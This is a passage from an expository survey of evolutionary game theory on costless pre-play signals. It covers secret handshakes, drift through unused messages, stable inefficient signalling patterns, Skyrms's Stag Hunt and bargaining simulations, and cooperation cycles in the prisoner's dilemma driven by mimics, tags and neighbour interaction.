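Residents may also defeat a handshake by copying it. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games* (Amaya 2004) considers firms that can change their messages quickly but their capabilities only slowly, since a new project may need a new factory. Residents have only the equipment for BAD, while mutants have the equipment for both moves and use the handshake. The residents have time to start sending B themselves before the mutants can spread, and the mutants then play GOOD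 with them.

Whether residents gain by passing for mutants depends on what a BAD player earns against GOOD. In the game above, that payoff is 0, so residents are better off being recognised. Amaya gives another game in which two GOOD players earn 9 each, two BAD players earn 7 each, and a BAD player who meets a GOOD one earns 8. Here residents gain by passing for mutants, and the mutants, who earn 0 in such meetings, can no longer tell each other from residents. If the 8 becomes a 6, residents no longer gain by doing this. Amaya proves that both conventions are stable if a BAD player earns more against GOOD than against BAD, and that only the efficient one is stable if a BAD player earns less.

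### Drift through an unused message

As long as nobody sends B, responses to it can drift, and g can rise by chance from one third to above one half, where sending B becomes advantageous. Kim and Sobel (1995) proved a theorem based on this observation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*.

Their population is finite and has two roles, with N individuals in each. Everyone follows a pure joint strategy, and in each round everyone plays once with everyone in the other role. Then somebody may revise, under four rules:

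- Only one individual changes strategy at a time.
- There is always a positive chance that an individual who did worst in his or her role gets to revise.
- The reviser may adopt any strategy that would have done at least as well against the current population, including one that nobody is using. Each such strategy has a positive probability.
- The reviser never adopts a strategy that would have done worse.

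This escape depends on individuals being free to switch to a strategy that does only as well as their current one. Suppose everyone sends A and plays BAD. An individual in role two may switch from answering B with BAD to answering it with GOOD without changing anyone's payoff, because nobody sends B. Others in role two may do the same, one after another. Once more than half of them would answer B with GOOD, an individual in role one who sends B and plays GOOD earns more than 1. Others in role one follow, and those in role two who still answer B with BAD now earn less than they would by playing GOOD, so they have reason to switch.

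If the population already uses every message, a message must first be freed. The individuals in role one can switch, one at a time, to the same best reply to role two. They then all send the same message, which leaves another one free, so two messages are enough.

Once everyone earns 2, the population cannot return to the inefficient convention. A reviser can adopt only a strategy that also earns 2 with everybody in the other role, and in this game nobody earns 2 unless the partner does too. Kim and Sobel prove the same for every game of common interest, where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other pair. From any starting point, payoffs in these games reach the efficient level with probability 1 and stay there. The Stag Hunt is one such game.

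Kim and Sobel acknowledge that this result implies little about speed. The path in their proof requires players in one role to keep revising their strategies while those in the other role keep theirs fixed, and they suspect that a population could remain at an inefficient outcome for a long time. The guarantee that it stays at the efficient outcome may fail if revisers sometimes adopt losing strategies or if many people revise at once. Other models that they cite do allow mistakes, and in these a population playing a pure coordination game spends nearly all its time at efficient outcomes as mistakes become very rare.

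Outside games of common interest, the theory can predict almost nothing because of the same freedom to drift. Suppose both players want to coordinate, but role one earns 2 and role two earns 1 under convention X, and the reverse under convention Y. If the population follows Y, role two's answers to an unsent message can drift towards X, and role one can then exploit that message. Later, role one's answers to an unsent message can drift towards Y, and role two can exploit that one. Kim and Sobel show that in any two-player game with at least two messages, every efficient payoff recurs infinitely often. Their result doesn't establish how much time the population spends at such payoffs, or at inefficient ones in between.

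They attribute this to unrestricted drift, since revisers may answer an unsent message with any move, even one that is never sensible in the base game. The result is much sharper when only role one can send messages. In that case, if the speakers' highest payoff occurs only at a strict equilibrium of the base game, the population ends up there and stays.

New signals can even unsettle a convention that was already efficient. Schlag gives an example with two moves, which we can call kind and spiteful. Two kind players earn 2 each. A spiteful player also earns 2 against a kind one, who earns only 1, and two spiteful players earn nothing. Without messages, kindness is evolutionarily stable because spiteful players do badly when they meet each other. With two messages, mutants can send the new one, be kind to others who send it, and be spiteful to everyone else. They always earn 2, while the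 residents earn less than 2 on average. Schlag proves that no set of states in this game with two messages is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics.

### An inefficient pattern with no message to spare

In the game with GOOD and BAD, Schlag also found an inefficient population that mutants using a handshake cannot invade. Residents send each of n messages equally often, and they play GOOD if their messages differ and BAD if they match. With two messages, half the population follows "send A, play BAD with A and GOOD with B" and the other half follows "send B, play GOOD with A and BAD with B".

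Two residents send the same message with probability 1/n, so the average payoff is

(1/n) · 1 + (1 − 1/n) · 2 = 2 − 1/n.

This is 1.5 with two messages, 1.75 with four and 1.9 with ten. Banerjee and Weibull describe the messages as "polite" to each other. Schlag calls this a "meeting dilemma", because everyone would do better meeting someone of another type than someone of their own.

The first mutant to consider improves the response to its own message. It sends A and plays GOOD with everybody, so it earns 2 when it meets another mutant. With two messages, however, half of the residents also send A, and they answer A with BAD. The mutant earns 0 with them and 2 with the others, for an average of 1, while residents earn 1.5. Any change in the response to a message that residents use lowers the mutant's payoff against residents in this way, and a rare mutant meets residents nearly all the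 time.

The remaining mutants respond exactly as residents do and differ only in how often they send each message. Let qᵢ be the share of the time that such a mutant sends message i. With residents it earns 2 − 1/n, as they do, because each message it sends has a chance of 1/n of meeting its like. With its own kind the chance of a match is the sum of the squares qᵢ², so it earns

2 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

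The shares add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/n, when they are all equal. The mutant therefore never earns more than 2 − 1/n with its own kind, and a mutant that always sends A earns only 1. A resident earns 2 − 1/n with any of these mutants, because its own messages are evenly spread.

This comparison meets the condition for neutral stability. If the residents use every available message, it also meets the stricter condition for evolutionary stability in the reduced form of the game, where responses depend only on the other player's message. In that case, any mutant that does as well as residents against residents, but sends the messages in different proportions, does strictly worse than residents once mutants meet each other.

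Now suppose three messages are available but residents use only A and B. If they would answer C with BAD, anyone who sends C earns at most 1, and the pattern is still neutrally stable with a payoff of 1.5. It isn't evolutionarily stable, because residents never send C, so a mutant that differs only in how it would answer C earns the same payoff as they do.

Banerjee and Weibull prove that every neutrally stable payoff comes from either a pattern of this kind or one of the two plain conventions. With n messages, these payoffs are 1, 1½, 1⅔ and so on up to 2 − 1/n, and 2 itself. They don't depend on what players earn when their moves differ, as long as the base game remains a coordination game. Rational-player theory allows many more payoffs. Even under a demanding refinement of Nash equilibrium, which requires an equilibrium to survive every possible pattern of small mistakes, payoffs can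 be arbitrarily close to any number between ⅔ and 2 if there are enough messages.

Schlag's theorem leaves only two possibilities for this game under the stronger test: the set of efficient strategies and the pattern that uses every message. With enough messages, even the worse of these gives a payoff close to 2. Schlag suggests that this may be a reason for large message sets to evolve, which Kim and Sobel's model can't explain because it needs only two messages.

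With a third move, a population can stay far from efficiency however many messages it has. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, uses a game whose three conventions are worth 3, 2 and 1. Residents again send all n messages equally often. They play the worst convention when their messages match and the middle one when they differ. They earn 2 − 1/n, as before, but the best convention would now give them 3. A mutant can't reach that convention because the residents already use every message it might use to identify itself. Schlag had shown that such populations are evolutionarily stable, and Heller adds that small costs of lying don't change this so long as they enter payoffs continuously.

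### Why both results hold

Kim and Sobel prove that the population in the GOOD and BAD game ends up with a payoff of 2, while Banerjee and Weibull find a series of stable payoffs below 2. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about time and who meets whom.

Neutral stability is a test against small invasions. The population that earns 1 and punishes B passes it, since any small group that sends B does worse than the residents. But the test allows harmless changes in how individuals would answer B, and it doesn't show where a long series of such changes leads. In Kim and Sobel's model the changes never stop, and in a finite population they eventually result in more than half of the players in one role answering B with GOOD.

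Banerjee and Weibull accept that a new signal can move a population out of an inefficient convention in the very long run, but argue that the medium run matters more for many economic questions. Neither theorem gives a time for this move, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular population is in the medium or the very long run. In a large population, chance alone changes the shares of equally successful strategies only slowly, which favours Banerjee and Weibull's emphasis on the medium run.

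The disagreement over the pattern that uses every message depends on whether the population has roles. Drift doesn't explain it, because drift acts on unused messages and this pattern has none. Suppose a single population has ten individuals and two messages, and five individuals send each message. Each individual earns 1 from meeting someone who sends the same message and 2 from meeting someone who sends the other. Someone who sends A meets four others who send A and five who send B, so she earns 14. If she switched to B, she would meet five who send B and four who send A, and earn 13. Kim and Sobel's own rules would forbid the switch, so the population would be stuck at an inefficient outcome.

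Suppose there are two roles of ten individuals each, again evenly divided between messages A and B. Someone in role one meets five of each kind in role two and totals 15 with either message, so she may switch from B to A without lowering her total. If she does, six individuals in role one send A, and in role two those who send A total 14 while those who send B total 16. More individuals in role two then send B, which makes A more attractive in role one. Eventually everyone in role one sends A, everyone in role two sends B, and they all play GOOD with everyone they meet and earn 2.

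Banerjee and Weibull reach the same conclusion. If individuals know which position they occupy in each meeting, mutants can send one message in the first position and another in the second. These mutants earn as much against residents as residents do, and they earn 2 with each other. Only the payoffs 1 and 2 then remain neutrally stable. More generally, Schlag's *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?* (1994) shows that when two separate populations with a common interest interact, the efficient outcomes form the only evolutionarily stable set, whereas a single population can also have inefficient stable strategies.

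Kim and Sobel say that their theorem for common-interest games also holds for a single population if there are at least two messages for every individual and everyone always has some chance of revising, because somebody can then always find an unused message. The efficient result for a single population therefore depends on the number of messages growing with the population. An inefficient convention can persist only if there are few enough messages for the population to use them all.

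### Messages that arrive wrongly

Residents can punish a new message without lowering their own payoff only if nobody ever receives it. Bhaskar (1998), in *Noisy communication and the evolution of cooperation*, removes this condition by letting messages change in transit without the sender's knowledge. A resident who receives an unfamiliar message may then be facing another resident who sent the usual one and is about to play as usual, so punishing the message lowers the receiver's expected payoff.

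Bhaskar shows that when communication is noisy, an inefficient population can't punish messages that its members don't send, so mutants can use these messages to coordinate on the efficient outcome. Every neutrally stable strategy in his model is efficient. This result is stronger than Kim and Sobel's in one respect, because it doesn't rely on a long period of drift. Noise restricts drift by making responses affect payoffs when they otherwise wouldn't, which allows evolutionarily stable sets to exist in a wider class of games.

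Besides adding noise, Bhaskar departs from the standard model by letting individuals condition their behaviour on their role, as Banerjee and Weibull point out. The example with ten individuals shows that roles alone are enough to break up the pattern that uses every message, so it would be wrong to credit the whole result to noise.

### When players want different conventions

In the examples so far, everyone has known that everyone prefers GOOD. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, consider players who want to coordinate but have private preferences about how. In one example, two pedestrians meet face to face and must pass on the left or the right. Each has a type u between 0 and 1, known only to herself. Coordinating on right is worth u to her, coordinating on left is worth 1 − u, and a collision is worth nothing. Before moving,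 both send a message, such as a glance or a slight turn.

A secret handshake is harder to define here, because a new way of playing may help some types and hurt others. Heller and Kuzmics require that it leave no type worse off and make some type better off. They don't think it is enough to raise the average payoff before people learn their types, since people usually know what they want by the time they signal, and a type that stands to lose wouldn't join in. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the players have exchanged messages, another round of talk couldn't move them to an equilibrium that is better in this sense.

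Suppose that types are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and that everyone ignores messages and goes to the side they prefer. This is an equilibrium, but half of all meetings end in a collision. Now let people signal their preferred side. If two people prefer the same side, they both take it, and if they disagree, they choose a side by a fair lottery. Every type's expected payoff rises by exactly ¼, so the first equilibrium is not communication-proof.

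The players can run the lottery themselves, without a coin or an umpire. Each adds a random 0 or 1 to their message, and both go left if the two digits differ and right if they match. Neither can influence the odds, because the other's digit is random.

Heller and Kuzmics prove that an equilibrium is communication-proof exactly when the players never fail to coordinate, choose the side they both prefer whenever there is one, and send messages that reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly. These equilibria differ only in how often players go left when they prefer different sides, which can be always, never or anything in between. They remain equilibria if players' beliefs about each other's types change.

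The third property can lower the total payoff. Suppose the players go left unless both prefer right, and a pedestrian with u = 0.9 meets one with u = 0.4. They go left and earn 0.1 and 0.6, a total of 0.7, although going right would have given them 1.3. But if players chose a side based on how strongly each claimed to prefer it, everyone who preferred right would claim to have u = 1. New signals can remove collisions and missed agreements, but they can't in general produce the highest total payoff.

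The proof also assumes that the action each type prefers to coordinate on is the safer choice when the other player might choose either one. This holds for the pedestrians, who earn nothing from a collision whichever side they chose. It fails for a Stag Hunt player who most prefers hunting stag together but would hunt hare if unsure what the other player will do. Heller and Kuzmics show that when the population includes such types, an equilibrium in which players sometimes fail to coordinate can be communication-proof.

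## Can signals decide the outcome and then lose their meaning?

Once Robson's mutants have taken over, everyone sends B and plays GOOD, so B no longer carries any information. The signal mattered only while the population was changing. *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (Skyrms 2002) found that this can also happen without an invasion, in populations that start as a random mixture of all the joint strategies. Skyrms studied a Stag Hunt and a bargaining game under the replicator dynamics, each with and without costless messages.

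### A Stag Hunt with suspect promises

In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, two stag-hunters earn 15 each and two hare-hunters earn 7 each. If their moves differ, the hare-hunter earns 8 and the stag-hunter earns nothing. Each player therefore does better when her partner hunts stag, so even a player who plans to hunt hare would like to promise stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that rational players should learn nothing from such promises.

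Without messages, if a share x of the population hunts stag, stag earns 15x on average and hare earns 7 + x. These are equal at x = ½, so half the possible starting populations lead to stag and half to hare. With two messages there are eight joint strategies. Zollman (2005) reports in *Talking to Neighbors* that 75% of 10,000 random starts ended with everyone hunting stag, 13% with everyone hunting hare, and 11% in a new mixed population.

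A rough count accounts for these figures. There are three kinds of meeting (A with A, B with B, and A with B), and each works like a small Stag Hunt of its own. A-senders, for example, do better to hunt stag with each other if more than half of them already do. Suppose each kind of meeting is equally likely to tip towards stag or hare, independently of the others. That gives eight equally likely combinations:

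- In one of them, every meeting leads to hare (12.5%).
- In another, only meetings between A and B lead to stag, which produces the mixed population (12.5%).
- In the other six, the senders of at least one message hunt stag among themselves, and the whole population ends up hunting stag (75%).

If only the A-senders hunt stag among themselves, they earn more than the B-senders, and B disappears. If both groups hunt stag among themselves but hare with each other, the larger group earns more and takes over. The three kinds of meeting aren't independent, because the same individuals take part in all of them, but the count comes close to the simulated results. This suggests that messages help by giving stag-hunting several chances to get started.

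The populations that end up hunting hare usually still use both messages, which leaves none free for a secret handshake.

### Measuring information that disappears

In a random starting population, messages always correlate slightly with behaviour, if only by accident. The Kullback-Leibler measure shows how much a message changes the probabilities of what the other player will do. For a player who has sent A, the information in a received message s is

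I(s) = Σ P(act | s) log₂ [P(act | s) / P(act)],

where the sum runs over the other player's possible acts. It is zero if the message leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one bit if it settles a question whose two answers were equally likely.

The table shows such a player at four invented stages of a run that ends in stag-hunting. The last column averages the information over the messages she receives.

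| Stage | Partners who send A | A-senders who hunt stag with her | B-senders who hunt stag with her | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Late | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 |
| End | 100% | 100% | none left | 0 |

At the early stage, she earns 7.5 on average whether she always hunts stag or always hunts hare. If she hunts stag with A-senders and hare with B-senders, she earns 8.2. So 0.03 bits are enough for selection to act on. As more A-senders adopt this rule, A becomes a better sign of stag-hunting, and sending A becomes more profitable. This continues until nobody sends B. A then carries no information, because P(stag | A) and P(stag) are both 1. With a slightly different start, B could have spread instead.

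Messages raise the share of starting populations that reach all-stag from 50% to 75%, but this effect can't be detected from the final population alone. In that population, everyone sends A and hunts stag, and everyone could keep hunting stag at the same payoff without the messages. All-stag is also evolutionarily stable in the game without messages, so its stability is no evidence that messages were involved. In a later paper, *Natural Social Contracts* (2013), Skyrms concludes that static analysis reveals very little about interactions of this kind.

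The information measure alone doesn't establish that the messages caused this rise. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths object that Skyrms's measure shows only that signals carry information. They propose a causal measure of whether information flows through the signals.

Miller and Moser (2003) tested causation more directly in *Communication and Coordination* by removing the individuals who responded to messages. Their model has 30 agents, each a small computer program that can exchange meaningless tokens with its partner before choosing stag or hare. Successful programs reproduce, and half the offspring mutate. In a million generations without tokens, the population was mostly hunting hare 96% of the time and never mostly hunting stag. With two tokens, and programs just complex enough to respond to them, it was mostly hunting stag 86.5% of the time.

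Programs that chose between stag and hare according to the tokens they received made up about 5% of a hare-hunting population. Their share rose to 61% around a switch from hare to stag, then later fell to about 8%. When Miller and Moser replaced every such program with a random one of another kind, switches from hare to stag stopped. Selection doesn't explain the later fall, since these programs earned about as much as the others. They were more vulnerable to mutation than the others, and a single mutation turned about 36% of them into another type. In this model the population loses both the information in the messages and most of its capacity to respond to them.

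### Populations that keep their signals

In 11% of Skyrms's runs, the population reached a mixed state that follows the pattern Schlag called a "meeting dilemma". Half the individuals send A and half send B, and each hunts stag only with those who send the other message. Zollman calls them Individualists. Each earns 7 in half her meetings and 15 in the rest, for an average of 11.

Here each message continues to carry a full bit of information. The population is also stable under the replicator dynamics. If A-senders become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less than B-senders, so the shares even out again.

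Messages can therefore have a lasting effect in this game as well as a temporary one, but the lasting effect is less efficient. The population still needs its signals because half of its meetings still end in hunting hare.

### Dividing a cake

In Skyrms's bargaining game, two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. Each gets what they demand if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake. Otherwise, both get nothing.

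| Own demand | Other demands a third | Other demands half | Other demands two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half | 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |
| Two thirds | 2/3 | nothing | nothing |

Demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but a population can also settle into a wasteful mixture in which half its members demand a third and half demand two thirds. Both types then earn 1/3 on average, while someone who demands half earns only 1/4. Without messages, 62% of starting populations reach the equal split.

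With three messages there are 3 × 3³ = 81 joint strategies, and Skyrms reports that over 98% of starting populations reach the equal split. Messages can help here as they do in the Stag Hunt. If some A-senders in the wasteful mixture demand half from each other and a third from everyone else, they earn 1/2 among themselves and 1/3 elsewhere, so they do better than the rest.

But some of the rise from 62% to 98% may come from how the random starts are generated. When 81 strategies receive random shares, the differences tend to average out, so among the senders of any one message, each of the three demands on a given partner typically starts within about ten percentage points of a third. If the three demands are equally common in the game without messages, demanding a third or a half earns 1/3, while demanding two thirds earns 2/9. Players who demand two thirds therefore become rarer, which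 makes demanding half the best choice, and the population reaches the equal split without help from messages. The Stag Hunt comparison doesn't have this problem, because equal shares of stag and hare lie on the boundary between the two basins.

The bargaining game also allows mixed populations in which messages stay informative. Suppose there are three messages, each sent by a third of the population, and everyone demands half from people who send a different message. Among senders of the same message, half demand a third and half demand two thirds. The average payoff is 4/9, and this mixture is evolutionarily stable. Even so, such populations can attract less than 2% of starting points.

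### When players meet only their neighbours

The replicator equation assumes that any player may meet any other. Zollman instead placed 10,000 players on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each player plays with her eight neighbours, then copies the most successful of them if that neighbour did better than she did.

Zollman first tried Lewis's game with two equally likely states. All 10,000 random starts ended with only signalling systems, and almost always with both of them, each in its own regions. In a well-mixed population this coexistence would collapse as soon as one code gained a slight lead. It lasts on the grid because a player on a border can see a neighbour further inside her own region who communicates perfectly, so she has no reason to copy anyone across the border. A signal from a random member of the population reveals very little about the state, but a listener who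 knows the sender's region learns the state exactly, which Zollman calls regional meaning.

Zollman's Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 2 for stag and 1 for hare, ended differently from Skyrms's. In almost every run, six of the eight joint strategies survived, and on average more than 99.9% of players hunted stag. Some would have hunted hare if they had received the other message, but their neighbours never sent it to them.

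The signals carried almost no information about what a neighbour would do, since nearly everyone hunted stag. They still carried information about the sender's type, meaning how she would respond to messages she wasn't currently receiving, and in some regions that information was perfect. This depends partly on the rule that players never switch to a strategy that does only as well as their current one. When Zollman relaxes that rule, the types spread out within their regions and some of the regional meaning disappears.

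The signals don't account for all of this stag-hunting. In Skyrms's earlier simulations on the same kind of grid without messages, stag-hunting took over from 99% of random starts. Messages make more difference when everyone already hunts hare. Two mutants are then enough to start an invasion, even if the second appears later than the first, whereas without messages at least six neighbouring players must switch to stag at the same time.

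The grid also removes the stable mixture of Individualists. In simulations that began with only Individualists and averaged one mutation per generation, every population ended up hunting stag, after an average of 107 generations.

### Does risk blunt the messages?

In *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games*, Blume (1996) argues that messages without prior meaning work less well when the efficient action is risky. In his main example, only one of the two players can send messages. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt hare, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the hare-hunter gets 8 and the stag-hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with probability above 7/8.

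Blume lets many individuals change strategy at once. Even if everyone is hunting stag, the listeners' responses to messages can then shift until half of them hunt stag only after message 1 and half only after message 2. A speaker then earns 4.5 on average from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting hare, whichever message she sends, so the population can move away from hunting stag. With two messages, this can't happen if stag is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal.

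More messages make the problem worse. In a safer game, two players earn 3 each from the good convention, 1 each from the bad one and nothing if they fail to coordinate. Suppose there are M messages, and each listener makes the good move after only one of them and the bad move after the rest, with listeners spread evenly across the messages. The good move then earns a speaker 3/M on average, and the bad one earns (M − 1)/M. With five messages, the bad move earns more.

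Blume's result for two speakers is more favourable. If both prefer the same equilibrium and messages have even a slight prior meaning, risk and the number of messages no longer matter. Blume's method makes no prediction for two speakers when messages have no prior meaning, which is the case Skyrms simulated.

Skyrms's 75% doesn't answer the objection either, because stag and hare are equally risky in his game. Zollman reports that Skyrms got similar results with several other payoffs, but the rough count from earlier suggests that messages help less as stag gets riskier. If all eight joint strategies start with random shares, the chance that enough A-senders hunt stag with each other is 50% when they need a majority, 26% when they need two thirds and 4% when they need seven eighths. Blume's payoffs require seven eighths, so stag-hunting would start among the senders of at least one message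 in only about 8% of populations. Without messages, 12.5% of starting populations lead to stag. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because eight random shares average out more than two do, but they give no sign that messages would help much.

Miller and Moser found a similar pattern in simulations that raised the payoff for hunting hare against a stag-hunter, which makes hunting stag riskier. When stag was the better choice only if at least 57% of the population hunted it, the best communicators spent over 99% of the time mostly hunting stag. When that threshold was two thirds, the share of time ranged from almost none to about 70%, depending on the programs' complexity and number of tokens. At somewhat higher risk, hare-hunting took over almost completely. But unlike in Blume's one-speaker game, having more tokens generally helped, perhaps because both agents could send them.

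On Zollman's grid, risk mattered much less. The average share of stag-hunters stayed above 96% until the payoff for hunting hare reached seven eighths of the payoff for hunting stag. But local interaction probably explains most of this, since stag-hunting did nearly as well on the grid without messages.

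## Can costless signals sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best to defect even if she is sure that her partner will cooperate, whereas in a Stag Hunt, a hunter who is sure that her partner will hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. Suppose two cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

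### Handshakes and mimics

Suppose everyone sends A and defects. Handshakers, who send B and cooperate only with others who send B, can invade this population just as they invade an inefficient convention in a coordination game. They earn 1 against residents and 3 against each other. If they make up a share ε of the population, they earn 1 + 2ε on average, while residents earn 1.

In the coordination game, nothing could undo the handshakers' takeover, but in the prisoner's dilemma a mimic can undo it by sending B and defecting. The table gives the payoff to the individual named in each row.

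| | Meets a defector who sends A | Meets a handshaker | Meets a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector who sends A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handshaker | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mimic | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If mimics make up a share m of a handshaking population, they earn 5 − 4m and handshakers earn 3 − 3m. The difference, 2 − m, is always positive, so the mimics take over. Everybody then sends B and defects. Because nobody sends A any more, a new group of handshakers can use it to recognise each other, until mimics copy that signal too.

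More careful handshakers would have the same problem. However complicated the rule an individual uses to decide when to cooperate, a defector could send the same messages and always defect. Other players can't tell the two apart before choosing their moves, so they treat both alike, and the defector earns at least 1 more in every meeting where the original would have cooperated. Therefore, in a large, randomly mixing population, no cooperative state can be a Nash equilibrium, let alone a stable one.

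Universal defection can be stable, but only if defectors already use every message. Suppose a share q of the defectors send B, and handshakers make up a share ε of the population. Handshakers lose 1 whenever they meet a defector who sends B. They do better than defectors who send A only if 2ε is greater than (1 − ε)q. If 1% of defectors send B, handshakers need to make up about 0.5% of the population. Even then, defectors who send B do better still, earning 1 + 4ε. In a large population with steady mutation, a few defectors usually send any given message, so mimics are already present when handshakers first appear.

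Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya studied this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2001), using a repeated game in which the handshake is costly. They found that the population cooperates for a positive share of the time even as the mutation rate approaches zero. A higher payoff to defection can increase cooperation in their model.

### How much of the time does a small population cooperate?

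If a population keeps cycling, the useful quantity is the share of time it spends cooperating. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, calculated this share for a finite population whose signals have no meaning at the start. As Huttegger and colleagues describe the model, everyone plays everyone else, and then one randomly chosen individual compares her average payoff with that of another. She copies the other's strategy with probability

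1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other's payoff minus her own. When β is zero she copies at random, and when β is large she nearly always copies someone who did better and hardly ever someone who did worse.

As in the Moran process with very rare mutation, the population occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. With this imitation rule, a single mutant takes over a population of N with probability

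ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ e^(−βD(k))),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, and D(k) adds up the mutants' payoff advantage over the residents when there are 1, 2 and so on up to k mutants. In the long run, the jumps into each state balance the jumps out of it, which determines the share of time spent there.

A simplified case shows why more signals help. Suppose there are M signals, and for each signal there are only two strategies, always defecting and shaking hands. Let N be 20 and β be 1, with the payoffs used above. A handshaker with an unused signal takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.20, four times the 0.05 for a neutral mutant. A mimic takes over a population of handshakers with probability 0.88. Other routes between cooperation and defection are unlikely enough to ignore.

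A defecting population can be invaded through any of the M − 1 signals it doesn't use, whereas a handshaking population is vulnerable only to mimics of its own signal. If the population cooperates for a share h of the time, the balance is

(1 − h)(M − 1) × 0.20 = h × 0.88.

The next table gives the resulting values of h, along with those for two larger populations.

| Population | 2 signals | 5 signals | 10 signals | 20 signals |
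|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 48% | 67% | 81% |
| 100 | 10% | 32% | 51% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 14% | 26% | 43% |

Larger populations cooperate less because handshakes are harder to start in them. The first handshaker gains nothing because it has nobody to cooperate with, and each additional one makes less difference in a larger population. A handshaker's chance of taking over falls from 20% in a population of 20 to 3% in a population of 1,000. A mimic's chance hardly changes with population size because it benefits immediately from everyone it meets.

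The full model allows every possible response to every signal, which changes the exact figures but not the direction of the effect. *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* reports that more signals benefit cooperators, who come to discriminate between signals and so avoid being cheated. Huttegger and colleagues add that a small population with many signals may spend most of its time cooperating, even though defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

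Santos and colleagues also applied the method to the Stag Hunt, where signals again increase the time spent cooperating, and more signals increase it further. The main difference is that mimics do badly in the Stag Hunt. When stag is worth 2 and hare is worth 1, a mimic who hunts hare among stag-hunting handshakers earns 1 while they earn nearly 2. With the same simplified strategies, N = 20 and β = 1, the population hunts stag about 27% of the time without signals and about 99% with two. (The first figure is below half because a stag-hunter can't meet herself, which matters in a group of 20.) In the prisoner's dilemma, the same population still defects about a fifth of the time even with 20 signals.

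These results depend on mutations being rare enough for the population to become uniform between them. That is a strong assumption for a large population, because more individuals can mutate and a successful mutant takes longer to spread.

### Cooperation by tags

Biologists and computer scientists have studied much the same process in work on tags, which are visible marks that individuals inherit or copy. In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod simulated agents that each had a numerical tag and a tolerance. An agent helped anyone whose tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping became common, even though agents did not meet repeatedly or have reputations.

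Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that the agents could not refuse to help others with an identical tag. The model therefore excluded mimics. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse, cooperation broke down.

In 2007, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak included such defectors in a finite population and found that cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles instead of lasting. Cooperators share a tag until defectors acquire it and destroy cooperation among its carriers. Cooperation then starts again with a mutant that has a new tag. The simplified calculation above has the same mechanism. *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* connects the two literatures by treating a preference for one's own kind as a strategy in a cheap-talk prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest version, a player distinguishes only between her own message and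 all others, and a handshaker cooperates with players who send her own message and defects on everyone else.

### Cheap talk between neighbours

Three linked papers examine whether a single signal can do more to sustain cooperation when individuals interact only with their neighbours. All three use a donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give her partner a benefit b. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A defector then gets 1 + r from a cooperator, who gets −r, where r = c/(b − c) measures how hard the dilemma is. When r is 0.02, the benefit is 51 times the cost, and when r is 0.2, it is six times the cost. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is considerably harder, because on the same scale a defector gets 2 from a cooperator, who gets −0.5.

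Before playing, each individual either signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) includes the first four strategies in the table below. The suspicious cooperator appears only in the later papers.

| Strategy | Signals? | With a signaller | With a silent player | Reasoning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
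| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates | None |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects | γ |
| Strategic defector | Yes | Defects | Defects | γ |
| Unconditional defector | No | Defects | Defects | None |
| Suspicious cooperator | No | Defects | Cooperates | γ |

The reasoning cost γ represents the mental effort of lying or responding to what others say. Song and colleagues take this idea from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish quick intuition from slower deliberation.

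Song and colleagues found that cheap talk did little in a well-mixed population with r at 0.2. Cooperators survived when payoffs only weakly influenced imitation, but defectors took over as that influence grew. They then placed 40,000 players on a square grid like Zollman's, but with each player interacting with four neighbours instead of eight. Players imitated one of their neighbours by the rule given above, with β at 10, so payoffs strongly influenced imitation. One update in 100,000 was a random mutation.

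On the grid, cooperation survived because three strategies kept replacing each other. Conditional cooperators spread into areas of unconditional defectors because they cooperated within their own clusters and silent players couldn't exploit them. Unconditional cooperators then replaced the conditional cooperators because they didn't lose payoff to reasoning. Unconditional defectors could then invade the area, and the cycle started again.

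With r at 0.2, the outcome depended on γ. When γ was 0.1, strategic defectors exploited the conditional cooperators, and unconditional cooperators died out. When γ was between about 0.16 and 0.26, lying reduced payoffs too much to be worthwhile, and both kinds of cooperator survived alongside unconditional defectors. Above that range, conditional cooperation also reduced payoffs too much, and defection took over.

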